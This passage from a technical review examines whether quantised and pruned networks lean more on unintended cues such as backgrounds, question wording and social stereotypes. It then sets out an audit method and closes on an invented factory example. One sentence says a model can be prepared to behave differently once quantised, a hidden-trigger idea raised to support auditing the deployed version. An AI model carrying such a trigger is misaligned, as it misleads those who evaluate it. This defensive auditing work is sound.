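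Some individual results changed much more than these averages. With 4-bit GPTQ, the share of Qwen2.5-14B's explanations that passed the hint test on eSNLI dropped from 90.0 to 41.8 per cent, while its CC-SHAP score rose from 0.819 to 0.895. The same pattern appeared on HealthFC, a dataset of medical claims. The unweighted mean of the published hint-test results falls by about 3.5 points with this compressed model included and 1.9 without it. The compressed model may be faulty, since *Through a Compressed Lens* found that 4-bit GPTQ cut Qwen2.5-14B's recall of facts from 73.1 to 25.2 per cent, while the other three Qwen2.5 models lost between 1 and 3 points. But Llama3-70B's CC-SHAP score on eSNLI also fell sharply with 4-bit bitsandbytes, from 0.741 to 0.278.

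CC-SHAP comes closest to measuring which input features a model uses, but the published score only compares the inputs' contributions to the answer with their contributions to the explanation. If compression made both rely on the same irrelevant word, the score could rise. Comparing the contributions to the answer before and after quantisation would directly test whether the model uses different features, and the method already computes those contributions.

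The inserted-word test has a related weakness, because its score depends both on how often the inserted words change the answer and on how often the explanation mentions them when they do. If the words change 20 of 100 answers and the explanation mentions them in 5 of those cases, 15 explanations are unfaithful and the score is 85 per cent. If the words change 40 of a compressed model's answers and the explanation mentions them in 10 of those cases, the score falls to 70 per cent, although the explanations still mention the words in a quarter of the cases where they change the answer. The score would be lower because the compressed model depends more on the inserted words, not because its explanations are less honest. Reporting the two rates separately would distinguish these causes.

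## Behavioural tests of whether compressed models rely on unintended features

Attention weights, attribution maps and internal features can show that a compressed model uses its input differently, but not that it now uses the wrong feature. A shift in a heat map from a bird's head to its wing, for example, may be harmless. Testing whether compression makes a model rely more on an unintended feature requires inputs in which the intended and unintended cues point to different answers. Few researchers have run such tests on quantised models, so part of the evidence comes from experiments designed for other purposes.

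### Separating the bird from its background

Waterbirds is a standard dataset for this purpose. The task is to tell land birds from water birds, and each image shows a bird cut out of one photograph and pasted onto a separate picture of land or water (*The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, 2021). In the training set, 73 per cent of the images show land birds on land, 22 per cent water birds on water, 4 per cent land birds on water and 1 per cent water birds on land (*Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, 2024). A network could therefore label 95 per cent of these images correctly from the background alone.

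Suppose a test set of 10,000 images has the same proportions, and a network gives these results before and after compression (the numbers are invented):

| Group | Images | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land birds on land | 7,300 | 7,008 (96%) | 7,081 (97%) |
| Water birds on water | 2,200 | 2,112 (96%) | 2,139 (97%) |
| Land birds on water | 400 | 328 (82%) | 248 (62%) |
| Water birds on land | 100 | 72 (72%) | 52 (52%) |
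| All | 10,000 | 9,520 (95.2%) | 9,520 (95.2%) |

Compression leaves average accuracy unchanged but lowers accuracy on images with a mismatched background from 80 to 60 per cent. The average stays the same because these images are few and the compressed network gains accuracy on the many images where the background is helpful.

A fall in accuracy on mismatched images is weaker evidence by itself. In those images the bird and the background favour different labels, so the network's score is closer to the point where the label changes, and the same disturbance causes more errors than on matched images. Suppose the bird adds 2 to the score for the correct label, and the background adds 1 if it matches and subtracts 1 if it doesn't. The average score is then 3 on matched images and 1 on mismatched ones. With normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of 1, the network labels 99.9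 per cent of matched and 84 per cent of mismatched images correctly. If rounding doubles the variance of the noise, these figures fall to 98 and 76 per cent, although the background's contribution hasn't changed. If the background's contribution instead rises to 1.5 and the noise stays at its original level, accuracy rises slightly on matched images and falls to 69 per cent on mismatched ones.

Swapping one cue at a time distinguishes these explanations. Moving the same bird from a land background to a water background changes the average score by 2 in the original network and the noisy one, but by 3 in the network that relies more on the background. Replacing the bird and keeping the background changes the average score by 4 in all three. The ratio of the two changes therefore measures how much the network relies on the background relative to the bird, and a general rise or fall in confidence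 does not affect it.

These tests need to use the exact version of the model that will be deployed, because someone can prepare it to behave differently once it is quantised.

### Quantised image models and unusual backgrounds

*Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test on quantised models. The study covered ten CLIP-type models, which label a picture by comparing it with short text descriptions, and 16 simulated quantisation methods. One of its tests used CounterAnimal, a set of animal photographs divided by whether the background is usual for the animal.

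Their main measure is the relative spurious gap, the share of accuracy that a model loses when the background is unusual:

RSG = (A_usual − A_unusual) / A_usual

If accuracy is 80 per cent with usual backgrounds and 60 per cent with unusual ones, the gap is 25 per cent of the accuracy with usual backgrounds. If compression lowers these accuracies to 76 and 50 per cent, the gap becomes 34.2 per cent, an increase of 9.2 points. A second measure, added vulnerability, is the relative loss of accuracy with unusual backgrounds minus the relative loss with usual ones. Here the losses are 16.7 and 5 per cent, a difference of 11.7 points.

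The table gives both measures in percentage points, with activations at 8 bits throughout.

| Method | Gap increase, 8-bit weights | 6 bits | 4 bits | Added vulnerability, 8 bits | 6 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple post-training quantisation | 2.6 | 2.8 | 12.5 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 10.3 |
| Quantisation-aware training | 1.6 | 2.1 | 9.1 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 9.1 |
| Rotation with learned steps | −0.1 | 0.2 | 4.0 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 4.4 |

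The third method rotates the activations to spread out large values, then learns the size of the rounding steps. It had no significant effect at 8 or 6 bits, but at 4 bits every method widened the gap.

Part of the increase for simple quantisation came with a large general loss of accuracy. For a single model, the ratio of added vulnerability to gap increase equals the ratio of the quantised model's accuracy with usual backgrounds to the original's accuracy with unusual ones. In the example, both ratios are 1.27. For simple quantisation at 4 bits, the published averages give a ratio of 0.82, which suggests that the quantised models often recognised animals against usual backgrounds less well than the originals did against unusual ones. This ratio is only a rough guide because the figures are averages over different models.

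The rotation method is better evidence, because its ratio at 4 bits is 1.1 and none of its models failed. Bouguerra and colleagues counted a quantised model as a failure if it lost more than 5 per cent of its accuracy on an ordinary test set, and simple quantisation failed in 62 per cent of cases. The wider gap at 4 bits is therefore unlikely to be only a by-product of a broken model. The gap could still reflect noise, because animals in unusual places are harder to recognise and CounterAnimal does not show the same animal against both backgrounds.

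Bouguerra and colleagues attribute the effect to the loss of fine detail. They split the models' internal image vectors into components and found that rounding errors drowned out those that varied least between images. They argue that these components help to distinguish an animal from its surroundings, so a model that loses them relies on the background instead. The measurements support only the claim that the components are lost. Testing whether this loss makes a model rely on the background would require removing the same components from a full-precision model and checking whether it then did worse on unusual backgrounds in particular.

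### Texture against shape

Bouguerra and colleagues also suggest that quantised models rely more on coarse features such as overall shape. The usual test of whether a model relies on shape or texture uses cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a boat with a chair's texture. Researchers do not appear to have published such a test on quantised or pruned networks.

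The standard score would need care in a comparison across precisions. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) gives it as

Shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)

where N_shape and N_texture count the answers that match the shape and the texture. Answers that match neither drop out. Suppose a network answers by shape for 20 of 100 images, by texture for 60 and with some other label for 20. Its shape bias is 0.25. If compression turns 30 of the texture answers into other labels, the shape bias rises to 0.40, although the network recognises no more shapes than before.

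The images also do not fully separate shape from texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) points out that the "texture" in them retains colours, contours and parts of silhouettes. An answer that matches the texture label may therefore still depend on shape.

### Whether answers still depend on the picture

Models that answer questions about pictures can rely on the wording of the question, another unintended cue. Saha, Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *BEFORE THE FLIP*, tested whether 4-bit weights push a model towards the answers it would give without seeing the picture. They asked LLaVA-1.5-7B 9,000 yes-or-no questions about which objects a photograph contained. To remove the picture, they replaced all its tokens with one fixed average token and left the question unchanged.

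Their measure uses the gap g between the scores for "yes" and "no". With two possible answers, it simplifies to

PRS = (g_compressed − g_original) / (g_no picture − g_original)

If the uncompressed model's gap is 4 with the picture and −2 without it, a compressed model with a gap of 3.5 has moved 0.5 of the 6 units toward the no-picture value, so its score is 0.08. Across the 8,277 questions for which removing the picture made a measurable difference, the average score was 0.009 at 8 bits and 0.076 at 4 bits.

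This result does not show that the 4-bit model ignored the picture more, because removing the picture changed its scores slightly more than the original's (median ratio 1.06). The result also depended on what replaced the picture. It was positive for the average token, which led to "no" for almost every question, and for tokens of all zeros, which led to "yes" for every question. A steady drift towards one answer could not produce both positive results, but lower confidence in answers given with the picture could. When Saha and colleagues used a plain grey photograph instead, the result was close to zero or negative. They warn against interpreting it as evidence of a general language prior.

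Only 265 of the 9,000 answers changed at 4 bits. Of these, 42.6 per cent matched the answer the model gave without the picture, compared with 42.7 per cent in a shuffled control. Without the picture, the model nearly always answered "no", so most of the changed answers went from "no" to "yes", away from the answer it gave to the question alone.

Rehman and Shafique (2026) compared the answers of three other models of this kind at 16, 8 and 4 bits, question by question, in *GHOST-Q*. With 4-bit weights, Idefics3 gained 0.4 points on a general test but lost 1.24 points on the object questions that Saha and colleagues also used. It got 257 of these object questions wrong that the original had answered correctly, and 145 right that the original had missed. The same 4-bit model gained 1.22 points on AMBER's existence questions, which also test whether an object is in the picture. Qwen3-VL at 4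 bits likewise lost 0.79 points on the object questions Saha and colleagues used and gained 1.28 on AMBER's.

If the models were using the picture less well, both scores should fall. A change in how readily they answer "no" could raise one score and lower the other, if "no" is the correct answer more often in AMBER. Reporting accuracy separately for questions with "yes" and "no" as the correct answer would test this explanation.

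### Images whose labels change after compression

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, an influential early study of such changes, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained a group of 30 networks for each level of pruning. They counted an image as affected by compression if the pruned group's most common label for it differed from the unpruned group's. They applied the same comparison to quantisation. They also tested whether accuracy on each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes had changed by more or less than average accuracy had.

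| Compression | Accuracy (%) | Classes affected | Images affected, of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68 | – | – |
| 30% pruned | 76.46 | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% pruned | 75.87 | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% pruned | 75.02 | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60 | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit | 76.65 | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit, dynamic range | 76.10 | 144 | 2,193 |
| 8-bit, fixed point | 76.46 | 119 | 2,093 |

Hooker and colleagues conclude that quantisation does less uneven damage than heavy pruning. The table supports this for pruning rates of 70 and 90 per cent, but those networks also lost more accuracy than the quantised ones. When pruning and 8-bit quantisation both left accuracy at 76.46 per cent, quantisation affected 119 classes and pruning affected 68.

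The 16-bit row gives a rough idea of the noise floor. Rounding to 16 bits should change very little, yet 2,019 images count as affected. The 58 affected classes are close to what chance would produce, since testing 1,000 classes at the usual 5 per cent threshold gives about 50 false positives. At 8 bits, the number of affected classes is clearly above the 16-bit figure, but the number of affected images is barely above it.

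Most of the affected images seem to have been hard cases. An unpruned network labelled only 39.8 per cent of them correctly, compared with 76.8 per cent of all test images. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to describe 1,230 images, and found that 44 per cent of the affected images required a fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab, compared with 9 per cent of the others. A further 20 per cent had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9 per cent of the others. Changes on such images are evidence of uncertainty, but don't show that the network switched to an unintended cue.

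Checking the changed images can still uncover such a cue. *Compress and Compare* (2024), which presents a tool for comparing compressed models, reports that one user found a 22 per cent loss of accuracy on pictures of stoves, although overall accuracy had fallen by only a few per cent. The affected pictures revealed a spurious correlation between stoves and microwaves. Editing out the microwaves would show whether the compressed model's answers depended on them.

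### Compressibility and resistance to spurious correlations

Experiments on network size suggest that a network with less capacity can rely less on simple cues such as the background. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) found that on the worst group of Waterbirds images, a small model had an error of 26.6 per cent, while models large enough to fit every training image had at least 42.4 per cent. However, the small model was small from the start of training, and pruning a trained network may have a different effect.

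Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, found that large learning rates, which move the weights further at each training step, help make networks both easier to compress and less reliant on spurious cues. They trained networks at different rates on data in which a simple cue usually, but not always, predicts the label. In one dataset of handwritten digits, colour matched the digit in 97.5 per cent of training images but did not predict it in the test images.

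Networks trained with large learning rates did better on such tests and also kept more of their accuracy after pruning. For images with a dim intended digit and a brighter, misleading one, integrated gradients attributed more of these networks' output to the intended digit. Barsbey and colleagues trace the benefit partly to the rare training examples in which the cues conflict. At high learning rates, the networks make confident mistakes on these examples, which lead to large corrections.

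Barsbey and colleagues measure compressibility by removing between 10 and 90 per cent of a network's neurons or filters and dividing the remaining accuracy by the original accuracy. The test images break the link between colour and digit, so a network that scores well must still recognise digits after pruning without help from colour. This shows that a network can be both compressible and resistant to a misleading cue. It doesn't show that pruning strengthens that resistance, because the learning rate affects both compressibility and resistance, and a general loss of accuracy would also lower the score. They measured only pruning, so we don't know whether large learning rates also protect networks against the effects of quantisation.

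### Stereotypes as unintended cues in language models

In language models, the unintended cue is often a person's social group. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, compared ten models with 50 quantised versions of them on 13 datasets. Up to 21 per cent of responses flipped between biased and unbiased even where the overall bias score did not change significantly, because the flips in the two directions roughly cancelled out.

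The 21 per cent figure comes from a dataset of open-ended conversations, and another model, Llama Guard 3, judged whether each response was harmful. On some of the datasets Hua and colleagues checked, only 40 to 55 per cent of the changes it flagged were real, so they treat the flip rates there as upper bounds. On two datasets with fixed answer options, which did not need this judge, 13 to 14 per cent of responses flipped.

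Uncertainty explains many of the flips. Responses with high uncertainty changed 10 to 20 per cent of the time, while confident ones changed less than 2 per cent on most datasets. One of the two fixed-option datasets was BBQ, which asks, for example, which of two people did something when the text does not say. The correct answer is that it can't be determined, but the models gave that option almost no probability. Their typical uncertainty was 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1, the value for an even split between two of three options. Many flips on BBQ were therefore between two people to whom the model gave nearly equal probability, so they are not evidence of a stronger stereotype.

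The effect of quantisation differed between social groups. Across the quantised versions of Qwen2.5-14B, biased responses about short people fell by 10.3 per cent, while those about men rose by 7 per cent. Hua and colleagues also report changes ranging from −14.1 to +18.6 per cent "within the same model", but the extremes come from Qwen2.5 models of different sizes.

In two of the study's datasets, the model predicts whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars or will default on a loan, and only the person's gender, race or age is changed, one at a time. Quantisation had a negligible effect on the overall bias scores for both datasets. These are the study's closest equivalent to the bird-and-background test, and they give little sign that quantised models rely more on the irrelevant attribute.

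In *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) found that quantisation slightly increased stereotyping. One of their tests, WinoBias, asks which person in a sentence a pronoun refers to. The correct answer fits a gender stereotype about occupations in half of the sentences and contradicts one in the other half. Quantisation tended to lower overall accuracy and widen the gap between the two halves, with accuracy falling most on the sentences that contradict a stereotype. As with mismatched backgrounds, added noise could produce the same pattern without the model relying more on stereotypes.

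Their BBQ results are easier to separate from a general loss of ability because they also measured accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The table shows the BBQ bias score and MMLU accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B. A higher bias score means more answers followed stereotypes when the text did not give enough information to answer the question.

| Version | MMLU accuracy (%) | BBQ bias score |
|---|---|---|
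| Original | 63.1 | 3.8 |
| AWQ, 8-bit weights | 62.0 | 5.7 |
| AWQ, 4-bit weights | 64.8 | 7.0 |
| AWQ, 3-bit weights | 42.6 | 13.0 |
| SmoothQuant, 4-bit weights, 8-bit activations | 47.5 | 2.3 |

At 4 bits with AWQ, the bias score nearly doubled while general accuracy rose slightly, so a loss of ability can't explain the increase. In the last row, ability fell sharply and measured bias also fell. In Qwen2.5-14B, 4-bit AWQ lowered the bias score from 2.2 to 1.6, so AWQ does not increase bias in every model.

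A model's bias score can rise because it names a person more often, even if its preference for the stereotype is no stronger. Under BBQ's usual scoring, a model that names a person in 10 of 100 questions, 7 times in line with the stereotype and 3 times against it, scores 4 per cent. If it names a person in 20 questions, split 14 to 6, it scores 8 per cent. Quantisation may only have made Llama less likely to answer that the question can't be determined. When the text did contain the answer, quantisation changed the bias score by less than one point in most cases, so there is little evidence that stereotypes began to override information in the text.

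Hua and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B but found negligible changes in overall bias on BBQ. Their results may differ from those of Marcuzzi and colleagues because the two studies obtained answers differently. Hua and colleagues selected the option to which the model gave the highest average probability per token, which almost ruled out the answer "can't be determined". Marcuzzi and colleagues used the text the model generated. Scoring the same quantised models both ways would show how much of the disagreement comes from the scoring method.

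## How to audit what a compressed model attends to

Many of the published comparisons are hard to interpret because the researchers tested a simulated model, did not measure a noise floor, or compared only heat maps. To avoid these problems, an auditor can first run the version that users will get, then choose inputs that could reveal a change, and then measure the noise floor, which is how much the results vary without compression. Next, comparing attention and attribution maps suggests which features to test. Finally, editing those features in the input shows whether the answers depend on them.

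### Running the deployed version

Researchers often simulate quantisation by rounding the numbers to a low-precision grid but storing and multiplying them in 16 or 32 bits. Bouguerra and colleagues did this because standard libraries did not support quantising weights and activations together in the way they needed. To check that the rounding had taken effect, they counted the distinct values in the weights and activations, which is a sensible first check on any compressed model. A 4-bit format allows at most 16 distinct values for each scale.

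*A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training* (2026) warns that a simulated 4-bit model is not directly comparable with one that runs on integer kernels, the low-level programs that multiply the stored integers. The gap is sometimes small, as in *JOMP* (2026), a study of neural video compression in which the simulated and integer versions differed by 0.3 percentage points on a standard measure of coding efficiency. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) distinguishes quantisation error, the difference between the full-precision and integer results, from simulation error, the difference between the integer and simulated results. An auditor who needs a simulated copy, for instance to compute gradients, should check that the simulation error is much smaller than the quantisation error on the audit's own inputs.

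The software that runs a compressed model can reduce its accuracy more than the rounding does. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran a 4-bit version of Llama-3.3-70B in vLLM, a widely used serving program, and its accuracy was 17.70 per cent, compared with 57.15 per cent at 16 bits. The drop was much smaller when they spot-checked the same model in another program, so they suspect a bug in vLLM, which a simulation of the rounding would have missed.

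Much smaller numerical differences also change answers. Chen (2026), in *The Integer Alibi*, replaced one 8-bit kernel in vLLM with another and changed nothing else. Given the same inputs, the outputs of single layers differed by at most one step of the 16-bit format, but all 64 generated texts in the largest test changed. The changes occurred mostly where the most likely tokens had nearly equal scores. An audit should therefore record the program, kernel and hardware along with the bit width.

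The scoring rule has to stay fixed too. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026), changing only the rule for extracting the final answer from a model's text raised the model's measured accuracy on maths problems from 23.2 to 56.6 per cent.

Fast attention software usually computes attention outputs without storing the attention weights, so the auditor can record the deployed model's queries and keys and calculate the weights from them separately. This leaves the model's own computation unchanged.

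### Choosing the inputs

The original and compressed models need identical inputs, down to the resizing of images and the division of text into tokens. A random sample of ordinary inputs shows how often anything changes. Rare groups need extra examples, because a change confined to 1 per cent of inputs barely affects an average. The audit also needs pairs of inputs that differ in one known cue, such as the same bird in front of land and water. For language models, the auditor can plant a fact in a long text and ask about it, knowing which words contain the answer.

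How many inputs a group needs depends on the difference the auditor wants to rule out. For accuracy, Singh gives the formula

n = (2.486 √p / m)²

Here p is the share of inputs that exactly one of the two models gets right, and m is the largest difference in accuracy the auditor would accept. If the models are equally accurate, n inputs give an 80 per cent chance of confirming this to within m at the usual 5 per cent error rate. Across 1,707 published comparisons that Singh collected, the median p was 0.12. At that value, a margin of 2 percentage points requires 1,855 inputs, and a margin of 1 point requires four times as many. With 200 examples of a rare group, the auditor can confirm equal accuracy only to within about 6 points.

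An auditor who has to test many compressed versions of a model can save time by leaving out inputs on which the answer is unlikely to change. Kübler and colleagues ran an uncompressed language model ten times with some randomness and dropped the questions it always got right or always got wrong. This cut a test of 12,032 questions to 6,807, which still included 86 per cent of the answers that 4-bit quantisation flipped between right and wrong. Testing on the smaller set takes less computation but overstates how often compression changes answers.

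### Measuring the noise floors

An audit needs several noise floors because attention and attribution maps can differ for several reasons other than the compression itself.

| Comparison | Source of variation it measures |
|---|---|
| The same model, explained with different random seeds | Sampling in LIME and similar methods |
| The unrounded model before and after conversion | Software, hardware and input handling |
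| The original with and without random noise in its weights | General sensitivity to disturbance |
| Versions from one quantiser with different calibration data | Choice of calibration sample |
| Full-precision models trained with different seeds | Training |

A model's answers can flip between right and wrong after changes of software or hardware that should make no difference. When Kübler and colleagues repeated the same run of Llama-3.1-8B, 1.3 per cent of answers flipped, and up to 2.8 per cent flipped when they changed the program or hardware. With an 8-bit version, 7.5 per cent flipped. If only 3 per cent of a compressed model's answers flipped, that would therefore be little evidence that rounding had changed anything.

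*One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) includes code for the random-noise control. The code measures the root-mean-square rounding error in a weight matrix, or in each group of 128 weights, and adds random noise of that size to the original weights. If the noise shifts attention as much as rounding does, the shift probably comes from the size of the error, and a different quantiser will help only if its errors are smaller or do less harm.

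The choice of calibration sample can matter as much as the choice of method. Singh compared the quantisers GPTQ and AWQ at 4 bits, using five calibration samples for each of eight combinations of model and test. In five of the eight, the sample determined which quantiser scored higher. Attention shifts could also depend on the sample. If versions of the model calibrated on different samples all shift their attention towards the same tokens, the quantiser is the likely cause, but if each shifts differently, a new calibration sample may avoid the problem.

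Retraining shows how far attention moves between models that developers would consider equally good. This standard is lenient because two retrained models may rely on different cues, so a compressed model that stays within this noise floor could still have picked up an unintended feature. For large language models, repeating only the fine-tuning takes less compute than full retraining. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) measured how much graphs of internal features overlapped between fine-tuning runs with different seeds. The intersection-over-union averaged 0.963 over 15 pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.002, but averaged 0.880 when a random set of features replaced the learned ones. Because the overlap between runs depends on how it is measured, each measure in the audit needs its own noise floor.

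The number of retrained models compared with the original limits how firm a conclusion can be. If the compressed model came from the same distribution as R retrained models, it would have the lowest overlap with the original with probability 1/(R + 1). This probability is 20 per cent with four retrained models and 5 per cent with 19.

### Comparing attention patterns

Attention comparisons should start with individual heads, because opposite changes in two heads can cancel in an average. Quantisation keeps every head, so an auditor can compare each one with its original. A distilled student with a different design has no matching heads, so the auditor can compare only its total attention to a region of the input, or its attribution maps.

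To correct top-k overlap for chance, let o be the shared fraction of two lists of k tokens out of N:

κ = (o − k/N) / (1 − k/N)

The result is 0 when the lists overlap as much as expected by chance and 1 when they are identical. If two lists of 10 patches out of 196 share 7, o is 0.70 and κ is 0.68. A published intersection-over-union J converts to the shared fraction o = 2J/(1 + J). When attention favours certain positions, the auditor can replace k/N with the average overlap between one model's list for one image and the other model's list for a different image.

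The choice of k affects the result. Rababah and colleagues used the top three tokens because the single top token was too sensitive to small changes in rank and longer lists added noise. Reporting several values of k shows whether the conclusion depends on k.

A second measure compares the order of all pairs of tokens. For tokens a and b, let s be 1 if both models rank them in the same order and −1 if they don't, and let w = |Pₐ − P_b| be the difference between their attention weights in the original model. The weighted order score is

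A = Σ w s / Σ w

where the sums run over all pairs. The weighting stops pairs of background tokens from dominating the score. Suppose the original weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Without the weighting, swapping the last two tokens and swapping the first two would both give a score of 0.33. With it, the scores are 0.74 and 0.26.

The audit should also record attention entropy and the share of attention on an annotated region, such as the object in a photograph. The share is S = Σⱼ Pⱼ, the sum of the attention weights Pⱼ over the tokens j in the region. The table shows how the measures change when the same three weights flatten to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, and when the first and last tokens swap weights.

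| Measure | Flattening | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 overlap | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted order score | 1 | −1 |
| Entropy, before and after (bits) | 1.20, 1.47 | 1.20, 1.20 |
| Share on the first token, before and after | 0.67, 0.51 | 0.67, 0.09 |

Top-k overlap and the order score detect a shift, and entropy detects flattening. The regional share responds to both, so it needs a further calculation to separate them. The auditor raises each of the original weights to a power β and rescales them to sum to one:

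Pⱼ(β) = Pⱼ^β / Σₘ Pₘ^β

This changes how concentrated attention is but keeps the tokens' ranking by attention. The auditor chooses β so that the entropy equals the compressed model's, then compares the shares again. In the flattening example, β = 0.5 reproduces the compressed weights exactly, so flattening explains the whole change. In the shift example, the entropies already match, so β is 1 and the full gap of 0.58 remains.

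### Using two kinds of attribution method

Attention weights do not show how later layers use a token, so the audit also needs attribution maps. These should come from one method that uses gradients and another that alters the input, because the two kinds make different errors.

Rounding activations leaves gradient methods without a usable gradient. Suppose a layer rounds an activation x to the nearest whole number and multiplies the result by 3. The output is 3 at both x = 1.4 and x = 1.45, so the gradient there is zero, even though the output is 6 at x = 1.6.

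The straight-through estimator, the usual substitute, computes the gradient as if there were no rounding. In the example it gives a slope of 3, which is the correct average over many steps.

This substitute can be wrong for a particular network. If x never exceeds 0.4, it always rounds to zero and can't affect the output, but the straight-through slope is still 3. The map may then highlight pixels that no longer affect the output after rounding. Some software supplies no substitute. For example, *A Symbolic Neural CPU for Quantization-Simulated Writeback and Interpretable Program Execution* (2026) describes 8-bit rounding but no straight-through estimator of its own. An auditor should find out which gradient the software computes before interpreting the map.

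Methods such as LIME avoid the problem because they use only the model's outputs, so they can run on the deployed version itself. Their results contain sampling noise, and halving it requires four times as many altered copies of the input. Using the same copies for both models helps more than adding copies. If the sampling errors in the two maps have a correlation of 0.9, the variance of the difference between the maps is a tenth of what independent samples would give.

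Each method's map also has to depend on the model it explains. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a check that replaces the network's weights with random ones. If the map hardly changes, it doesn't explain the model. Guided backpropagation and deconvolution, two older gradient methods, fail this check. Passing is necessary but doesn't guarantee that a map is informative.

Attribution can be unreliable for language models. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues hid a sentence containing a password in irrelevant text and asked models for the password. They then measured the hit ratio, the share of total attribution that fell on the instructions, the hidden sentence and the question. For LLaMA-2-7B with 1,000 tokens of text, the best existing method had a hit ratio of 21 per cent, compared with 7.5 per cent if every token received the same score. With 4,000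 tokens, the method's hit ratio was 6.6 per cent. Much of the attribution went to common words such as "the" and to sentence boundaries.

The steep fall in the hit ratio exaggerates how much worse the best method became. About 75 tokens were relevant at every length, so the 4,000-token text spread the rest of the attribution over more than four times as many irrelevant tokens as the 1,000-token text. The average relevant token scored 3.3 times as high as the average irrelevant one at 1,000 tokens and 3.7 times as high at 4,000. The method could still pick out relevant words about as well as before, but its totals for whole passages became misleading. Zhang and colleagues' own method learns how much extra attention to each token would make the answer more likely. It raised the hit ratio to 42 per cent at 1,000 tokens, which still left more than half of the attribution on irrelevant text.

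An auditor can check whether an attribution method works equally well on the original and compressed models by running the planted-sentence test on both, with texts of equal length. If the method's hit ratio is lower on the compressed model, differences between the two models' attribution maps for other texts may come from the method.

### Editing the suspected feature

If the maps suggest that the compressed model relies more on some feature, the auditor edits that feature in the input and compares how much each model's output changes. Covering the feature with a grey patch is easiest but produces an unnatural image. Replacing it with ordinary content, such as a plain background, reduces that problem. The best edit swaps in another natural version of the same feature, because the edited image still resembles those the model was trained on.

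It is better to measure the effect in log-odds than in probabilities. The log-odds z of a label is the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of all other labels. A fall from 0.99 to 0.95 lowers z by 1.65, while a fall from 0.60 to 0.56 lowers it by only 0.16, so equal changes in probability can represent very different changes in the evidence. For an input x and its edited version x′, the effect of the edit on one model is

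E(x) = z(x) − z(x′)

and the difference between the models is

D(x) = E_compressed(x) − E_original(x)

A positive average D means the edit hurts the compressed model more. Two more edits help interpret this result. Changing an irrelevant region of similar size shows how much any edit affects the models, and changing the intended feature shows whether the compressed model has become more sensitive to edits in general.

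An auditor can change a language model's attention directly by adding a number to the attention scores of chosen words. Zhang and colleagues did this with a text containing contradictory passwords. Raising attention to the second password increased its probability from about 14 to 40 per cent and changed the model's answer. They also selected 50 maths problems in which a model had apparently overlooked an important word. Raising attention to that word corrected 45 of the answers. They did not report a control that raised attention to other words. With that control, an auditor could use the same intervention to test whether a compressed model's new mistakes come from a shift in attention.

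### Testing the difference on paired inputs

The two models receive the same inputs, so the test should compare them input by input. The auditor can average D over the n pairs and calculate the standard error of that average by dividing the standard deviation of D by √n.

If only labels are available, an exact version of McNemar's test works. Kübler and colleagues use it to compare accuracy, but it applies equally well to edits. Let b be the number of inputs for which the edit changes only the compressed model's label, and c the number for which it changes only the original's. If compression made no difference, each of these b + c inputs would be equally likely to fall into either group. The probability of a count of at least b would then be

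p = Σᵢ C(b + c, i) / 2^(b+c), with i running from b to b + c

where C(b + c, i) is the binomial coefficient. Inputs on which both models behave alike contain no information about the difference and drop out. For a typical case with 50 per cent accuracy and 10 per cent flips, Kübler and colleagues calculate that ignoring the pairing would make the difference look about 2.2 times as uncertain as it is.

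A paired test can also detect differences too small to matter. For DenseNet161, Rabbi and colleagues found that the 8-bit Grad-CAM maps were closer to the originals than the 4-bit maps were. The difference was statistically significant at the 0.1 per cent level, although the average correlations differed by only 0.002.

The reverse mistake is to treat a non-significant result as proof that nothing changed. To show equivalence, the auditor has to declare a margin in advance and check that the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within that margin. Singh examined 16 published claims of equivalence and found no declared numerical margin for any of them.

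Searching many maps for suspicious features will turn up some by chance. An auditor can avoid this by choosing the feature on one half of the inputs and testing it on the other half.

### An invented audit

The following example is invented. A factory uses a vision transformer to sort photographs of bottles into "sealed" and "unsealed", and wants to run a 4-bit version on its cameras. Most of the training photographs of unsealed bottles came from a production line with a blue conveyor belt, while the other lines have grey belts. The model is meant to use the cap to classify each bottle, but it may also use the belt colour.

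Each version is right on 1,880 of the 2,000 test photographs, an accuracy of 94.0 per cent. Each is also right on 60 photographs that the other gets wrong, so p, the proportion that only one version gets right, is 120/2,000, or 0.06. The 90 per cent interval for the difference in accuracy runs from −0.9 to +0.9 points, within the declared margin of 2 points.

The auditor then compares the 10 most attended of 196 patches in the last layer.

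| Comparison | Shared fraction | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|
| Original and 4-bit version | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Original and 19 retrained versions, average | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Original and 19 retrained versions, lowest | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| 4-bit versions with different calibration data | 0.82 | 0.81 |

The overlap between the original and the 4-bit version is below the lowest value for the retrained networks. The 4-bit versions overlap with one another much more than with the original, so the choice of calibration photographs is not the main cause. Attention mostly shifts from the cap to the belt rather than spreading out. The cap's share falls from 0.46 to 0.31 and the belt's rises from 0.12 to 0.27, while average entropy rises only from 5.1 to 5.2 bits.

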